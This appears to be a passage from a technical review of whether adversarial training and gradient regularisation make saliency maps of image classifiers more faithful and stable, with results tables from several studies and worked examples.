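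*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for data other than images. The results on text neither confirm nor rule this out, because the masking tests cannot separate a change in the explanation from a change in how the model responds to masking.

There are few tests from 2025 and 2026. Bhusal and colleagues ran ROAD, a deletion test that needs no retraining, but only on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. There seems to be no comparable test of adversarial training on large vision transformers or current language models, so the best evidence of improved faithfulness still comes from gradient maps of fairly small image networks.

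## Whether the explanation stays the same when the input barely changes

If an imperceptible change to a photograph moves the highlighted area from a kingfisher's beak to its tail, a reader cannot tell which map to believe, even if each map is faithful for its own input. To test input-side stability, experimenters usually add random noise to an image and compare the two maps. To test output-side stability, they divide the change in the map by the change in the network's output scores. An explanation attack is a harsher test because the attacker searches for the small change that distorts the map most, which random noise is unlikely to produce.

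A defence can make a map more stable relative to changes in the input but less stable relative to changes in the output. Suppose some noise changes an ordinary network's map by 10% and its logits by 0.5, so the ratio of map change to logit change is 0.2. After adversarial training, the same noise changes the map by 5% and the logits by 0.1, which raises the ratio to 0.5.

### Curvature and the change in a gradient

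Bhusal and colleagues analyse a network with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function of one number. The gradient at x is H′(w·x) w, so moving from x to x′ changes it by

|H′(w·x′) − H′(w·x)| × ‖w‖₂

Let M be the largest value of |H″|, the curvature of H. The slope H′ changes by at most M times the change in w·x, and w·x changes by at most ‖w‖₂ times the distance moved. Therefore

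‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ M ‖w‖₂² ‖x′ − x‖₂

The weight norm is squared because large weights both turn a small change in the input into a large change in w·x and multiply the resulting change in slope.

If the four-pixel cat network's score is the probability of cat, H is a logistic curve whose curvature never exceeds about 0.096, and ‖w‖₂² is 5.5. Changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 0.2, so the gradient, which has length 0.57, can change by at most 0.11. Halving all the weights would cut this bound to a quarter. The cat logit is linear, so its gradient never changes. Integrated gradients have a similar bound with an extra term for the slope of H, because they multiply the gradient by pixel values, which also change.

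The bound has limited relevance to real saliency maps. In a one-layer network, every gradient is a multiple of w, so only its overall strength can change between inputs, and a map scaled to full brightness always looks the same. In a deep network, different units matter for different inputs, so the pattern changes too.

Even a very stable prediction does not guarantee low curvature. For example, the score f(x) = 2x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has fine ripples. Its slope falls from 12 at x = 0 to −8 at x = 0.00314, although the score changes by only 0.006. Adversarial training limits how far the output can move within the attack budget, but ripples this small barely affect the loss, so training creates little pressure to remove them.

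### Stability under random noise

Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with a smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps after the first convolutional or residual block with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the channels, and adds the result to the unblurred maps. The idea is that sharp local fluctuations inside the network make the input gradient fluctuate too.

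On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.9% to 79.9% and raised robust accuracy from 9.5% to 67.7%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 80.5% and robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 54.3%. On ImageNette, the first fell from 96.3% to 70.8% and the second rose from 1.6% to 12.2%. The defended ImageNette network is hardly robust, even though it was trained against an attack with a budget of only 1/255. The robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high for a training budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, so the test attack may have been weaker. Smoothing changed both accuracies by less than a point on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNette images to 66.6%.

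The table gives the Gini index, which is higher for sparser maps, and Relative Output Stability (ROS), which, despite its name, is higher for less stable maps.

| Dataset and explainer | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Gini, smoothed | ROS, ordinary | ROS, adversarial | ROS, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, vanilla gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
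| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, vanilla gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, vanilla gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

In every row, adversarial training made the maps sparser and less stable relative to the output. The increases in ROS are mostly small, and each figure seems to come from a single network per variant, so some of the increases might be due to the choice of training seed.

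The definition of ROS also counts against sparse maps. For an attribution map φ and logits z, it is

ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

where x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and the division by φ(x) is pixel by pixel. Suppose noise changes each of four attributions by 0.01. In the even map (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), every attribution changes by 4%, and the numerator is 0.08. In the sparse map (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), three attributions change by 100%, and the numerator is 1.73. The same absolute change therefore scores about twenty times worse in the sparse map. Since adversarial training makes maps sparser, it could raise ROS without making the bright parts of a map any less steady. A version of the score that divided by the length of the whole map would avoid this.

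Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input without changing the prediction, then compared the explanation maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how closely two pictures match in local brightness, contrast and pattern. Similarity fell fastest for ordinary networks on all three datasets. Adversarial training slowed the decline, and smoothing slowed it further, most of all on ImageNette. Sparsity may raise the SSIM score, because two mostly black maps agree wherever both are black. Sparser maps could therefore have better SSIM scores but worse ROS scores.

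How much smoothing improved ROS depended on the dataset, the filter and the explainer. For the vanilla gradient, smoothing undid about two thirds of the increase on Fashion-MNIST but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter on Fashion-MNIST lowered ROS to 10.01 for the vanilla gradient, which was better than the ordinary network, but raised it to 11.94 for integrated gradients. On ImageNette, a filter that averages neighbouring values gave an ROS of 2.52 for the vanilla gradient and 5.03 for integrated gradients, both better than the ordinary network.

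The faithfulness test, ROAD, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy mixtures of their neighbours and measures how far performance falls, so a higher score is better. Adversarial training raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. It changed the vanilla gradient's scores by at most 0.03. Smoothing mostly preserved these results, but it raised the vanilla gradient's score on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19 and lowered the score of integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST to 0.28. As in other deletion tests, some of these changes could be due to differences in how the networks react to altered images.

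In the human study, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated vanilla-gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced each map. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. Average trust in the classification was 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 respectively. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% chose the ordinary network's. Some described the maps from plain adversarial training as sharper but incomplete.

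The participants rated how a map looked without seeing how it changed under noise, so they could not judge its stability. Smoothing raised the average trust rating by only 0.06, far less than adversarial training did.

### Attacks that imitate another image's map

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, challenge the common assumption that a network with robust predictions also has robust explanations. Their attacker takes an image x and a target image t, and looks for a small perturbation δ that makes the map of x resemble the map of t:

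min over δ of ‖I(x + δ) − I(t)‖₂²

Here, I denotes the explanation method, which in most of the experiments is the gradient multiplied by the input. In these experiments, an explanation counts as more robust if its map is still far from the target map when the attack ends.

Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, varying the weight of its penalty. They attacked 22,350 pairs of original and target images drawn from a set of 150. The first four columns of the table are their results, with squared distances in units of 10⁻⁷. The last two show how much of the initial distance the attack removed.

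| TRADES weight | Robust accuracy | Distance at start | Distance at end | Attack's gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 10.375 | 6.206 | 4.17 | 40.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.57% | 16.635 | 10.640 | 6.00 | 36.0% |
| 1 | 28.31% | 17.271 | 10.946 | 6.33 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 31.77% | 17.290 | 10.965 | 6.33 | 36.6% |
| 4 | 33.28% | 18.004 | 11.293 | 6.71 | 37.3% |
| 5 | 33.98% | 18.278 | 11.469 | 6.81 | 37.3% |
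| 10 | 34.87% | 18.643 | 11.592 | 7.05 | 37.8% |

TRADES makes explanations more robust if robustness is measured by the final distance, since the attacked map ends up almost twice as far from its target. It makes them less robust if the measure is how much the attack reduces that distance, which rises from 4.17 without TRADES to 7.05 at weight 10. As a share of the starting distance, the reduction hardly changes, at about 40% without TRADES and 38% with it. This suggests that the defence made little difference to how easily an attacker can steer the map.

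The relative gain is probably the fairest of these measures, because multiplying every map by a constant does not change it. The larger starting distance seems to explain most of the apparent improvement. Chen and colleagues observe that maps with fewer active pixels start further from their targets. Two sparse maps may share no bright pixels, so they can be further apart than two diffuse maps, which overlap almost everywhere. A defence that makes maps sparser can therefore raise the final distance without making any map harder to manipulate.

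To separate the two kinds of robustness, Chen and colleagues devised a training method called SEP. It adds to ordinary adversarial training a term that compares the map of an image with the map of a noisy copy:

L = L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ ‖I(x + ζ) − I(x)‖₂²

Here δ is an ordinary evasion attack and ζ is random noise. With a positive λ, training penalises maps that change under noise, and with a negative λ it rewards them. These are the results for the small CIFAR-10 network:

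| Training | Robust accuracy | Distance at start | Distance at end | Attack's gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 10.375 | 6.206 | 4.17 | 40% |
| Adversarial | 35.11% | 16.913 | 6.906 | 10.01 | 59% |
| SEP, positive λ | 35.25% | 3.565 | 1.269 | 2.30 | 64% |
| SEP, negative λ | 34.86% | 19.002 | 7.590 | 11.41 | 60% |

The defended networks have nearly the same robust accuracy, but their final distances differ by up to a factor of six. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy is not strongly linked to the robustness of explanations, and that making the map less sensitive to noise reduces the robustness of explanations. They contradict the second claim in their conclusion section, where they credit SEP with making explanations more robust.

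The curvature bound helps explain why steadier maps score worse. A positive λ cut the attack's gain from 10.01 to 2.30, as one would expect from lower curvature. The attacked maps still ended closer to their targets, because broad, similar maps start close together. This network is therefore preferable if the concern is that an attacker will change a map, but not if the concern is that one image's map will pass for another's.

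The same results are evidence that adversarial training does protect explanations in a larger network. With ResNet-18, it reduced the attack's relative gain from 45% to 15% on MNIST, from 46% to 29% on Fashion-MNIST, from 56% to 32% on CIFAR-10, from 61% to 32% on CIFAR-100 and from 53% to 25% on Tiny ImageNet. With the small network, the relative gain rose on CIFAR-10 and fell by only 2 to 6 percentage points on the other four datasets. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the architecture, which can't be seen from the final distance alone.

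Some of the figures also call for caution. On Fashion-MNIST, the small adversarially trained network is listed as having 62.85% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.98% under attack, so one of these figures is probably wrong. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a negative λ lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67.22% to 39.17%, so that network can hardly be compared with the others.

### Grad-CAM and dedicated defences

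Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology judged adversarial training more favourably in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. They attacked Grad-CAM heatmaps of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attacks changed only the heatmap, only the prediction, or both. When an attack aimed for a specific heatmap, the target showed a plain square. The attacker knew each defended network, adapted the attack to it and took 500 steps.

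Hahnemann and colleagues compared three established kinds of adversarial training that don't use explanations with three defences designed for explanations. The established methods are PGD training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to images that are difficult for the network. Among the defences designed for explanations, ATEX trains on inputs shifted at right angles to the gradient, CRC penalises differences between the explanation maps of an image and a randomly perturbed copy, and RAR penalises differences between the maps of an image and an attacked copy. They also built versions of the established methods, marked with an X, that train on explanation attacks and penalise changes to the map.

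The table shows the results for attacks that tried to make the map look like the square without changing the prediction. The researchers set the threshold for a successful attack from seven people's judgements of which maps looked close to the square. The last column is the mean squared difference between the maps of the original and the attacked image. All figures are averages over three networks.

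| Defence | Accuracy, unaltered images | Maps successfully attacked | Change in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.163 |
| PGD training | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.014 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.013 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.013 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.067 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.059 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.079 |
| X-PGD | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.065 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.041 |
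| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.011 |

The established methods almost completely stopped the attack. They also worked when the attacker had no target and tried only to change the map as much as possible. In that case, the map changed by 0.329 without a defence, between 0.017 and 0.023 with the established methods, 0.098 with ATEX and 0.175 with CRC. The established methods also took far less computation, since training on explanation attacks took about six times as long.

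Hahnemann and colleagues report that the existing defences reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 22 percentage points. The three established methods reduced it by about 12 to 17 points. X-TRADES is an exception, since it matched them against this attack but lost less than 4 points.

These defended networks began as copies of the ordinary ones, so their maps can be compared before and after the defence. On unaltered images, the three established methods changed the map by 0.036 to 0.047. They then prevented prediction-preserving attacks from changing it by as much.

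How well these methods protect the maps depends heavily on the attacks used in training. X-PGD failed when trained on attacks that keep the prediction. The square attack succeeded on only 1.3% of images when X-PGD was trained on attacks that change both the prediction and the map, and on 0.2% when it was trained on attacks that simply change the prediction. RAR showed the same pattern. For both methods, the protection of the maps seems to have come from learning to protect predictions.

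X-TRADES shows that a network can also have robust maps without robust predictions. The version in the table classified only 9.6% of images correctly under an ordinary evasion attack, compared with 4.9% for the undefended networks, yet its maps withstood the square attack. The Karlsruhe results, like those of Chen and colleagues, are evidence that the two properties are separate.

### How far the two studies disagree

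Chen and colleagues mainly argue that robust predictions do not guarantee robust explanations, and their SEP networks support this for their own measure. Hahnemann and colleagues find that established adversarial training happens to produce robust Grad-CAM maps. These claims can both be true, because ordinary adversarial training may usually make explanations more robust even though a specially designed training method can remove that benefit.

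The measures also differ. A map's distance from its target doesn't show how much the map changed, because it can move far without nearing the target, or end near the target because it started there. Hahnemann and colleagues measure the change from the original map directly, which is closer to what someone checking a prediction cares about. Their square target is also harder to reach than another photograph's map, since hardly any natural heatmap resembles it. But the established methods also ranked above ATEX and CRC under untargeted attacks, so the unusual target does not explain the result.

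Differences between the explainers may account for more of the disagreement. If adversarial training keeps the features in the last convolutional layer steady under attack, much of a Grad-CAM heatmap will stay steady too. An input gradient passes through every layer and can change abruptly even when those features barely change. Hahnemann and colleagues say the reasons for their result are still unclear, and they tested no other explainer, dataset or architecture.

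Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, provide a useful check because they attacked input gradients and measured the change from the original map. They scaled each map to length 1 and searched for the perturbation that changed its direction most, with a penalty for changing the outputs. They measured the change on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 2 (reversed). The maps explained the log-probability, which is unaffected by shifts common to all the logits.

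For a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, adversarial training lowered this sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21. Ignoring the penalty, that corresponds to turning the map by roughly 12 degrees instead of 35. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, but the difference was statistically significant. Adversarial training can therefore make gradient maps harder to manipulate as well, at least in a large convolutional network. Training with a high learning rate and no attacks gave an even lower sensitivity of 0.10. Chen and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 also suggest that adversarial training helps, so the main evidence against this benefit comes from their small networks.

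### Attention maps

The benefit was much smaller for a vision transformer. Its gradient maps were already fairly stable, and adversarial training lowered their sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.08. The stability of attention maps does not depend on the curvature of the score in the same way.

In most transformers, a softmax turns the raw attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The entropy of these weights measures how evenly they are spread. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the lowest entropy the weights can reach limits how far an attack can move them. A layer that can only spread its attention equally over four patches always has weights of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so no attack can change them. If the most concentrated weights a layer can produce are (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), moving the peak to another patch changes them by an ℓ2 distance of 0.28. A layer that can put all its attention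 on one patch can switch from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0), a distance of 1.41.

A training method can stabilise gradient maps and destabilise attention maps in the same network. According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, high learning rates do this because they reduce the curvature that affects gradients but also enlarge the weights that produce the attention scores, which allows attention to become more concentrated. In their experiments, layers with less uniform attention were also more sensitive. When they replaced softmax attention with a form whose weights need not sum to 1, the high learning rate made attention maps more stable too, although this depended strongly on the activation function.

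The theorem gives an upper limit on how far attention could move if an attacker were free to choose the weights, but it doesn't show that a small change to the pixels can produce those weights. It also shows why stability is a poor goal by itself, since a uniform attention map is perfectly stable but highlights no part of the image. The adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models come close to this, as their first-layer attention was almost the same for every image.

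### Whether the explainer or the network is unstable

When a small change to an input alters the network's decision, the explanation should change too, but some studies count this as instability. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained small networks to detect phishing websites and malicious network traffic, then measured how far evasion attacks shifted each feature's SHAP value. For phishing, the values shifted most for features that describe redirects and links to outside resources. The measure includes inputs on which the attack changed the prediction, so a large shift may correctly show that the network now relies on different evidence.

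Rajhans and Khawarey showed that SHAP values drift in security classifiers, but not whether a defence reduces the drift. They compared the ordinary and defended versions only on accuracy, which adversarial training improved under attack for both classifiers. Their multi-step attack was also weak. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a feature by at most 0.1 from the original input, even when the budget was 0.3. This probably explains why it did less damage than a single-step attack that used the whole budget.

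Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *Rethinking Robustness* that stability scores often penalise the explainer for the network's behaviour, because the network may process two images very differently even when they look alike to a person. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered copies of an image, and noise of 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. Comparing only images with the same predicted class does not solve the problem, because the network's score for that class may still differ greatly.

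The alternative measure from Kiourti and colleagues compares maps only for images that are close to the original and have a similar logit for the predicted class. They find such images by training a small image generator for each original. They tested the measure on pairs of networks, one trained properly and one stopped after an epoch or two, for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks in a pair, but an older measure, which compares maps for nearby images with the same predicted class, did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, the older measure put integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other.

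A consistent ranking does not prove that the measure is right, and the measure may be too permissive. In their examples, Kiourti and colleagues allow the logit to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of 148. None of their networks was adversarially trained, so it is also unknown whether the ranking would hold for defended networks.

The objection matters less for judging defences than for choosing an explainer. With the same explainer before and after adversarial training, a change in stability must come from the network, which is what the comparison is meant to detect. However, an explanation can get a good stability score and still be wrong. The rippled function's slope is 12 at one point and −8 a tiny distance away, so a gradient map that stayed the same would be wrong. The results of Kiourti and colleagues suggest a similar conflict between stability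 and faithfulness in trained networks. SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer by their measure but had the lowest faithfulness score, while integrated gradients were less stable and more faithful.

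## Defences that penalise gradients, and training that targets the explanation itself

Attackers follow the input gradient, and saliency maps display it. Adversarial training changes this gradient only indirectly, by training on attacked images, while gradient regularisation penalises it directly. If penalising the gradient makes a network robust, training a network to have better explanations might too. Several groups have tested that idea, but many of their methods also train on attacked images, penalise the size of the gradient or copy maps from a robust network. Any of these could make a network more robust even if the quality of its explanations had no effect.

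### From the worst loss to a gradient norm

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image x. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

An attacker wants to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping the ℓp norm of δ within ε. Hölder's inequality limits g·δ to ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the best perturbation reaches this limit. Therefore

max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖_q

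The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. A defence against ℓ∞ attacks should therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

For the four-pixel cat image, the loss is 0.554 and the ℓ1 norm of its gradient is 1.70. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.725, and the true value is 0.744. With a budget of 0.5, it predicts 1.41, and the true value is 1.87.

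The error comes from the curvature of the loss. If the curvature never exceeds M, the error is at most ½M‖δ‖₂². The ℓ2 size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂, can be large even when each pixel barely changes. In a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, changing every value by 4/255 makes ‖δ‖₂ about 6.1.

The formula also fails when the loss is flat at the image but steep nearby. Multiplying the cat network's weights and constant by 100 changes none of its decisions, but it raises the cat logit to 30 and makes the loss and its gradient practically zero. By the formula, an attack should have almost no effect, but an attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers the logit to −10 and raises the loss to 10. A small gradient can therefore be a case of gradient masking.

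### Computing the penalty

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested gradient regularisation as a defence. They used double backpropagation, which Drucker and Le Cun had introduced in 1992 to help networks generalise. It minimises

L(x) + λ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂²

Training with a gradient penalty requires two backward passes. The first computes the input gradient, and the second runs back through those calculations to compute how the size of that gradient depends on the weights. Training with the penalty took slightly more than twice as long per batch as ordinary training, while adversarial training took roughly three times as long.

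Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replaced the second derivative with a finite difference. Let d be the gradient scaled to length 1, which training treats as a constant. Then

‖g‖₂ ≈ (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h

Training now needs only the ordinary derivatives of two losses. For the cat image with h = 0.1, the estimate is 1.07 and the true norm is 1.00.

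To estimate the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, we move every pixel by h in the direction that raises the loss, subtract the original loss L(x) from the new loss, and divide by h. If we add this estimate to L(x) with a weight of h, the two L(x) terms cancel and only the loss at the altered image remains, which is the loss used in adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method. The two defences therefore differ partly in step size, since a tiny h measures the slope at the image and a larger h measures the average slope between the image and an attacked copy.

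Jacobian regularisation usually penalises the gradients of all the logits instead of the gradient of the loss. The Jacobian is the table of these gradients, and the penalty is typically the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Shrinking a gradient and redirecting it

A penalty on the size of a gradient can leave the explanation unchanged, because every entry can shrink by the same factor. If we divide the weights and the constant of the cat network by ten, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient falls from 1.70 to 0.20. The map, once scaled to full brightness, stays the same, and so does every decision. The network is also no more robust, because an ℓ∞ change of just over 0.075 flips the prediction both before and after the division.

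But shrinking also makes the network less confident, which raises the loss on the unaltered image from 0.554 to 0.678. To keep both the loss and the penalty low, a network needs a large gap between its logits and a small gradient. The ratio of the two also determines robustness. To first order, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction from class y to class j has the size

‖δ‖_p ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇(z_y − z_j)‖_q

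Scaling the gap and the norm by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. A linear model can therefore raise this ratio across a balanced dataset only by shifting weight to features that add more to the gap per unit of norm, which changes the direction of the explanation map.

Jacobian regularisation can also redirect a map by discouraging terms that the logits share. The bird classifier described earlier has logits 2w + 5b for "kingfisher" and 5b for "sparrow", where w is the brightness of the water and b that of the bird. The shared 5b makes the map highlight the bird, although b does not affect the probabilities. The squared entries of the Jacobian sum to 54. Removing 5b reduces the sum to 4, and using the logits w and −w, which give the same probabilities, reduces it to 2. A penalty on the loss gradient does not discourage the shared term, because the term cancels in that gradient.

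### Early results on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They compared gradient regularisation with defensive distillation and with adversarial training on single-step attacks. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, a version of it that aims for a chosen wrong class, and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes one or two pixels at a time until the network predicts the target class.

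In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the gradient-regularised networks were the most accurate on strong attacks designed to fool other networks. The gradient-regularised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks designed for them, and the resulting images also fooled all the other networks. Someone with access to a network would attack it directly, so accuracy on attacks designed for other networks is weak evidence of robustness by current standards.

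The gradient maps of the regularised networks looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, though Ross and Doshi-Velez made no quantitative claim about them. In their experiments, adversarial training improved the maps only slightly, whereas Tsipras and colleagues later saw a striking improvement. This is probably because their adversarial training was weaker than that of Tsipras and colleagues: it used single-step attacks and gave half the weight to unaltered images.

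Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran an experiment in which 11 people each saw 30 attacked digits without the original labels and named the two most plausible labels for each. The participants did not rate any explanations. The table shows how often people considered the attacker's target the most plausible label, and how often the network's mistake was "reasonable", meaning that people found the target plausible or could not recognise any digit.

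| Judgement and dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Gradient-regularised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target most plausible, MNIST | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Target most plausible, SVHN | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| Mistake reasonable, MNIST | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| Mistake reasonable, SVHN | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The experiment measured something close to the plausibility of counterfactual explanations. The differences in reasonable mistakes between the ordinary and regularised networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so they could be due to chance. JSMA keeps altering an image until the prediction changes or it reaches a limit, so it alters images more heavily when a network resists small changes. The heavier alteration alone may make the images look more like the target, or like nothing at all.

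### Gradient regularisation on ImageNet

For years, gradient regularisation seemed much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) largely closed the gap in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* by training a Swin vision transformer on unaltered ImageNet photographs with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it classified 51.58% of images correctly, compared with 56.12% for a network trained on three-step PGD attacks. On unaltered images, it scored 77.78% and the adversarially trained network scored 77.20%. Each training batch took 63% as long as in adversarial training.

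The gap was only 0.42 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and 1.18 points at 2/255. This comparison slightly favours the gradient penalty, because the adversarially trained network was trained for a larger budget of 4/255.

The activation function made the greatest difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs or SiLUs, which have a similar shape but no sharp corner. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under the same AutoAttack.

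| Activation | Gradient penalty, unaltered | Gradient penalty, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The derivative of the penalty doesn't include these jumps, so an optimiser that follows it can miss chances to shrink the gradient by moving a switching point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also had to use an adaptive optimiser and start with a very low learning rate. Earlier attempts may have failed because of the ReLU jumps or because they were optimised differently.

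Two checks provide evidence against gradient masking, an obvious worry with a defence that shrinks gradients. Attacks designed for the adversarially trained network left the gradient-regularised network with 63.59% accuracy, while direct attacks left it with 54%. If its gradients were masked, one would expect the direct attacks to do less damage than the transferred ones. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's component attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points.

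They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. The gradient penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 and 77.74% on unaltered images. Adversarial training gave 42.05% and 69.81%. The results table lists a training budget of 4/255 for the adversarially trained network, half the test budget. If that is not a labelling error, training with the full budget would probably have widened the gap under AutoAttack.

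The remaining gap on ImageNet is consistent with the weakness of the first-order formula. The penalty controls the slope only at the image itself, while adversarial training also covers the area around it. At unaltered images, the two transformers had the same average gradient norm and nearly the same ratio of curvature to gradient norm. Along the path of an attack, however, the curvature, gradient and loss rose faster in the gradient-regularised network than in the adversarially trained one.

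Training on single-step attacks can be worse than penalising the gradient at the image itself. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the transformer on single-step attacks, it eventually became robust only to attacks of that kind. At one point, it classified 52% of images correctly under a single-step attack but only 9.78% under a 100-step PGD attack. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse in this way.

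The penalty also moved the explanations from flat areas to edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of each pixel's saliency with the logarithm of the edge strength at that pixel. Scaling down a whole map by a constant factor does not affect this correlation. It averaged −0.45 for the ordinary transformer and +0.56 for both robust ones. This agrees with the ROAR comparison by Zeng and colleagues, in which Jacobian regularisation performed almost as well as adversarial training.

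The two defences produced maps that differed in sparsity. The adversarially trained transformer's gradients had more values very close to zero, even though the other network's training penalised the ℓ1 norm directly. Almost all of this extra sparsity was in the green colour channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspect this is connected to how cameras record green light but could not test it. Doubling the gradient penalty on green slightly reduced accuracy both with and without an attack.

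### Penalising the wrong reasons

A penalty on the whole gradient does not specify which features a network should use. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a method that does. An annotator marks features that should not matter, and training minimises the usual loss plus

λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

where Aᵢ is 1 for a marked feature and 0 for any other. If the annotator marks every feature, the method becomes a form of gradient regularisation. If the annotator marks only the river in photographs of kingfishers, the penalty discourages the network from using the river and leaves it free to use the bird.

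Ross chose to shrink gradients at irrelevant features instead of enlarging them at relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and far from the decision boundary it should often be small. The method helps when the training data contain a misleading clue that will be absent later. It doesn't necessarily stop an evasion attack, because gradients at relevant features can stay large and an attacker can alter those features too.

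### Maps copied from a robust network

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether training a network to have interpretable gradients makes it robust. Their objective is

L(x) − λ_d cos(∇z_y, I) + λ_m ‖∇z_y‖₂

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and I is the target map. The cosine rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the last term is an explicit penalty on the gradient's size. The targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with all values close to the average set to zero. The new network did not train on attacked images, but its targets came from a network that did.

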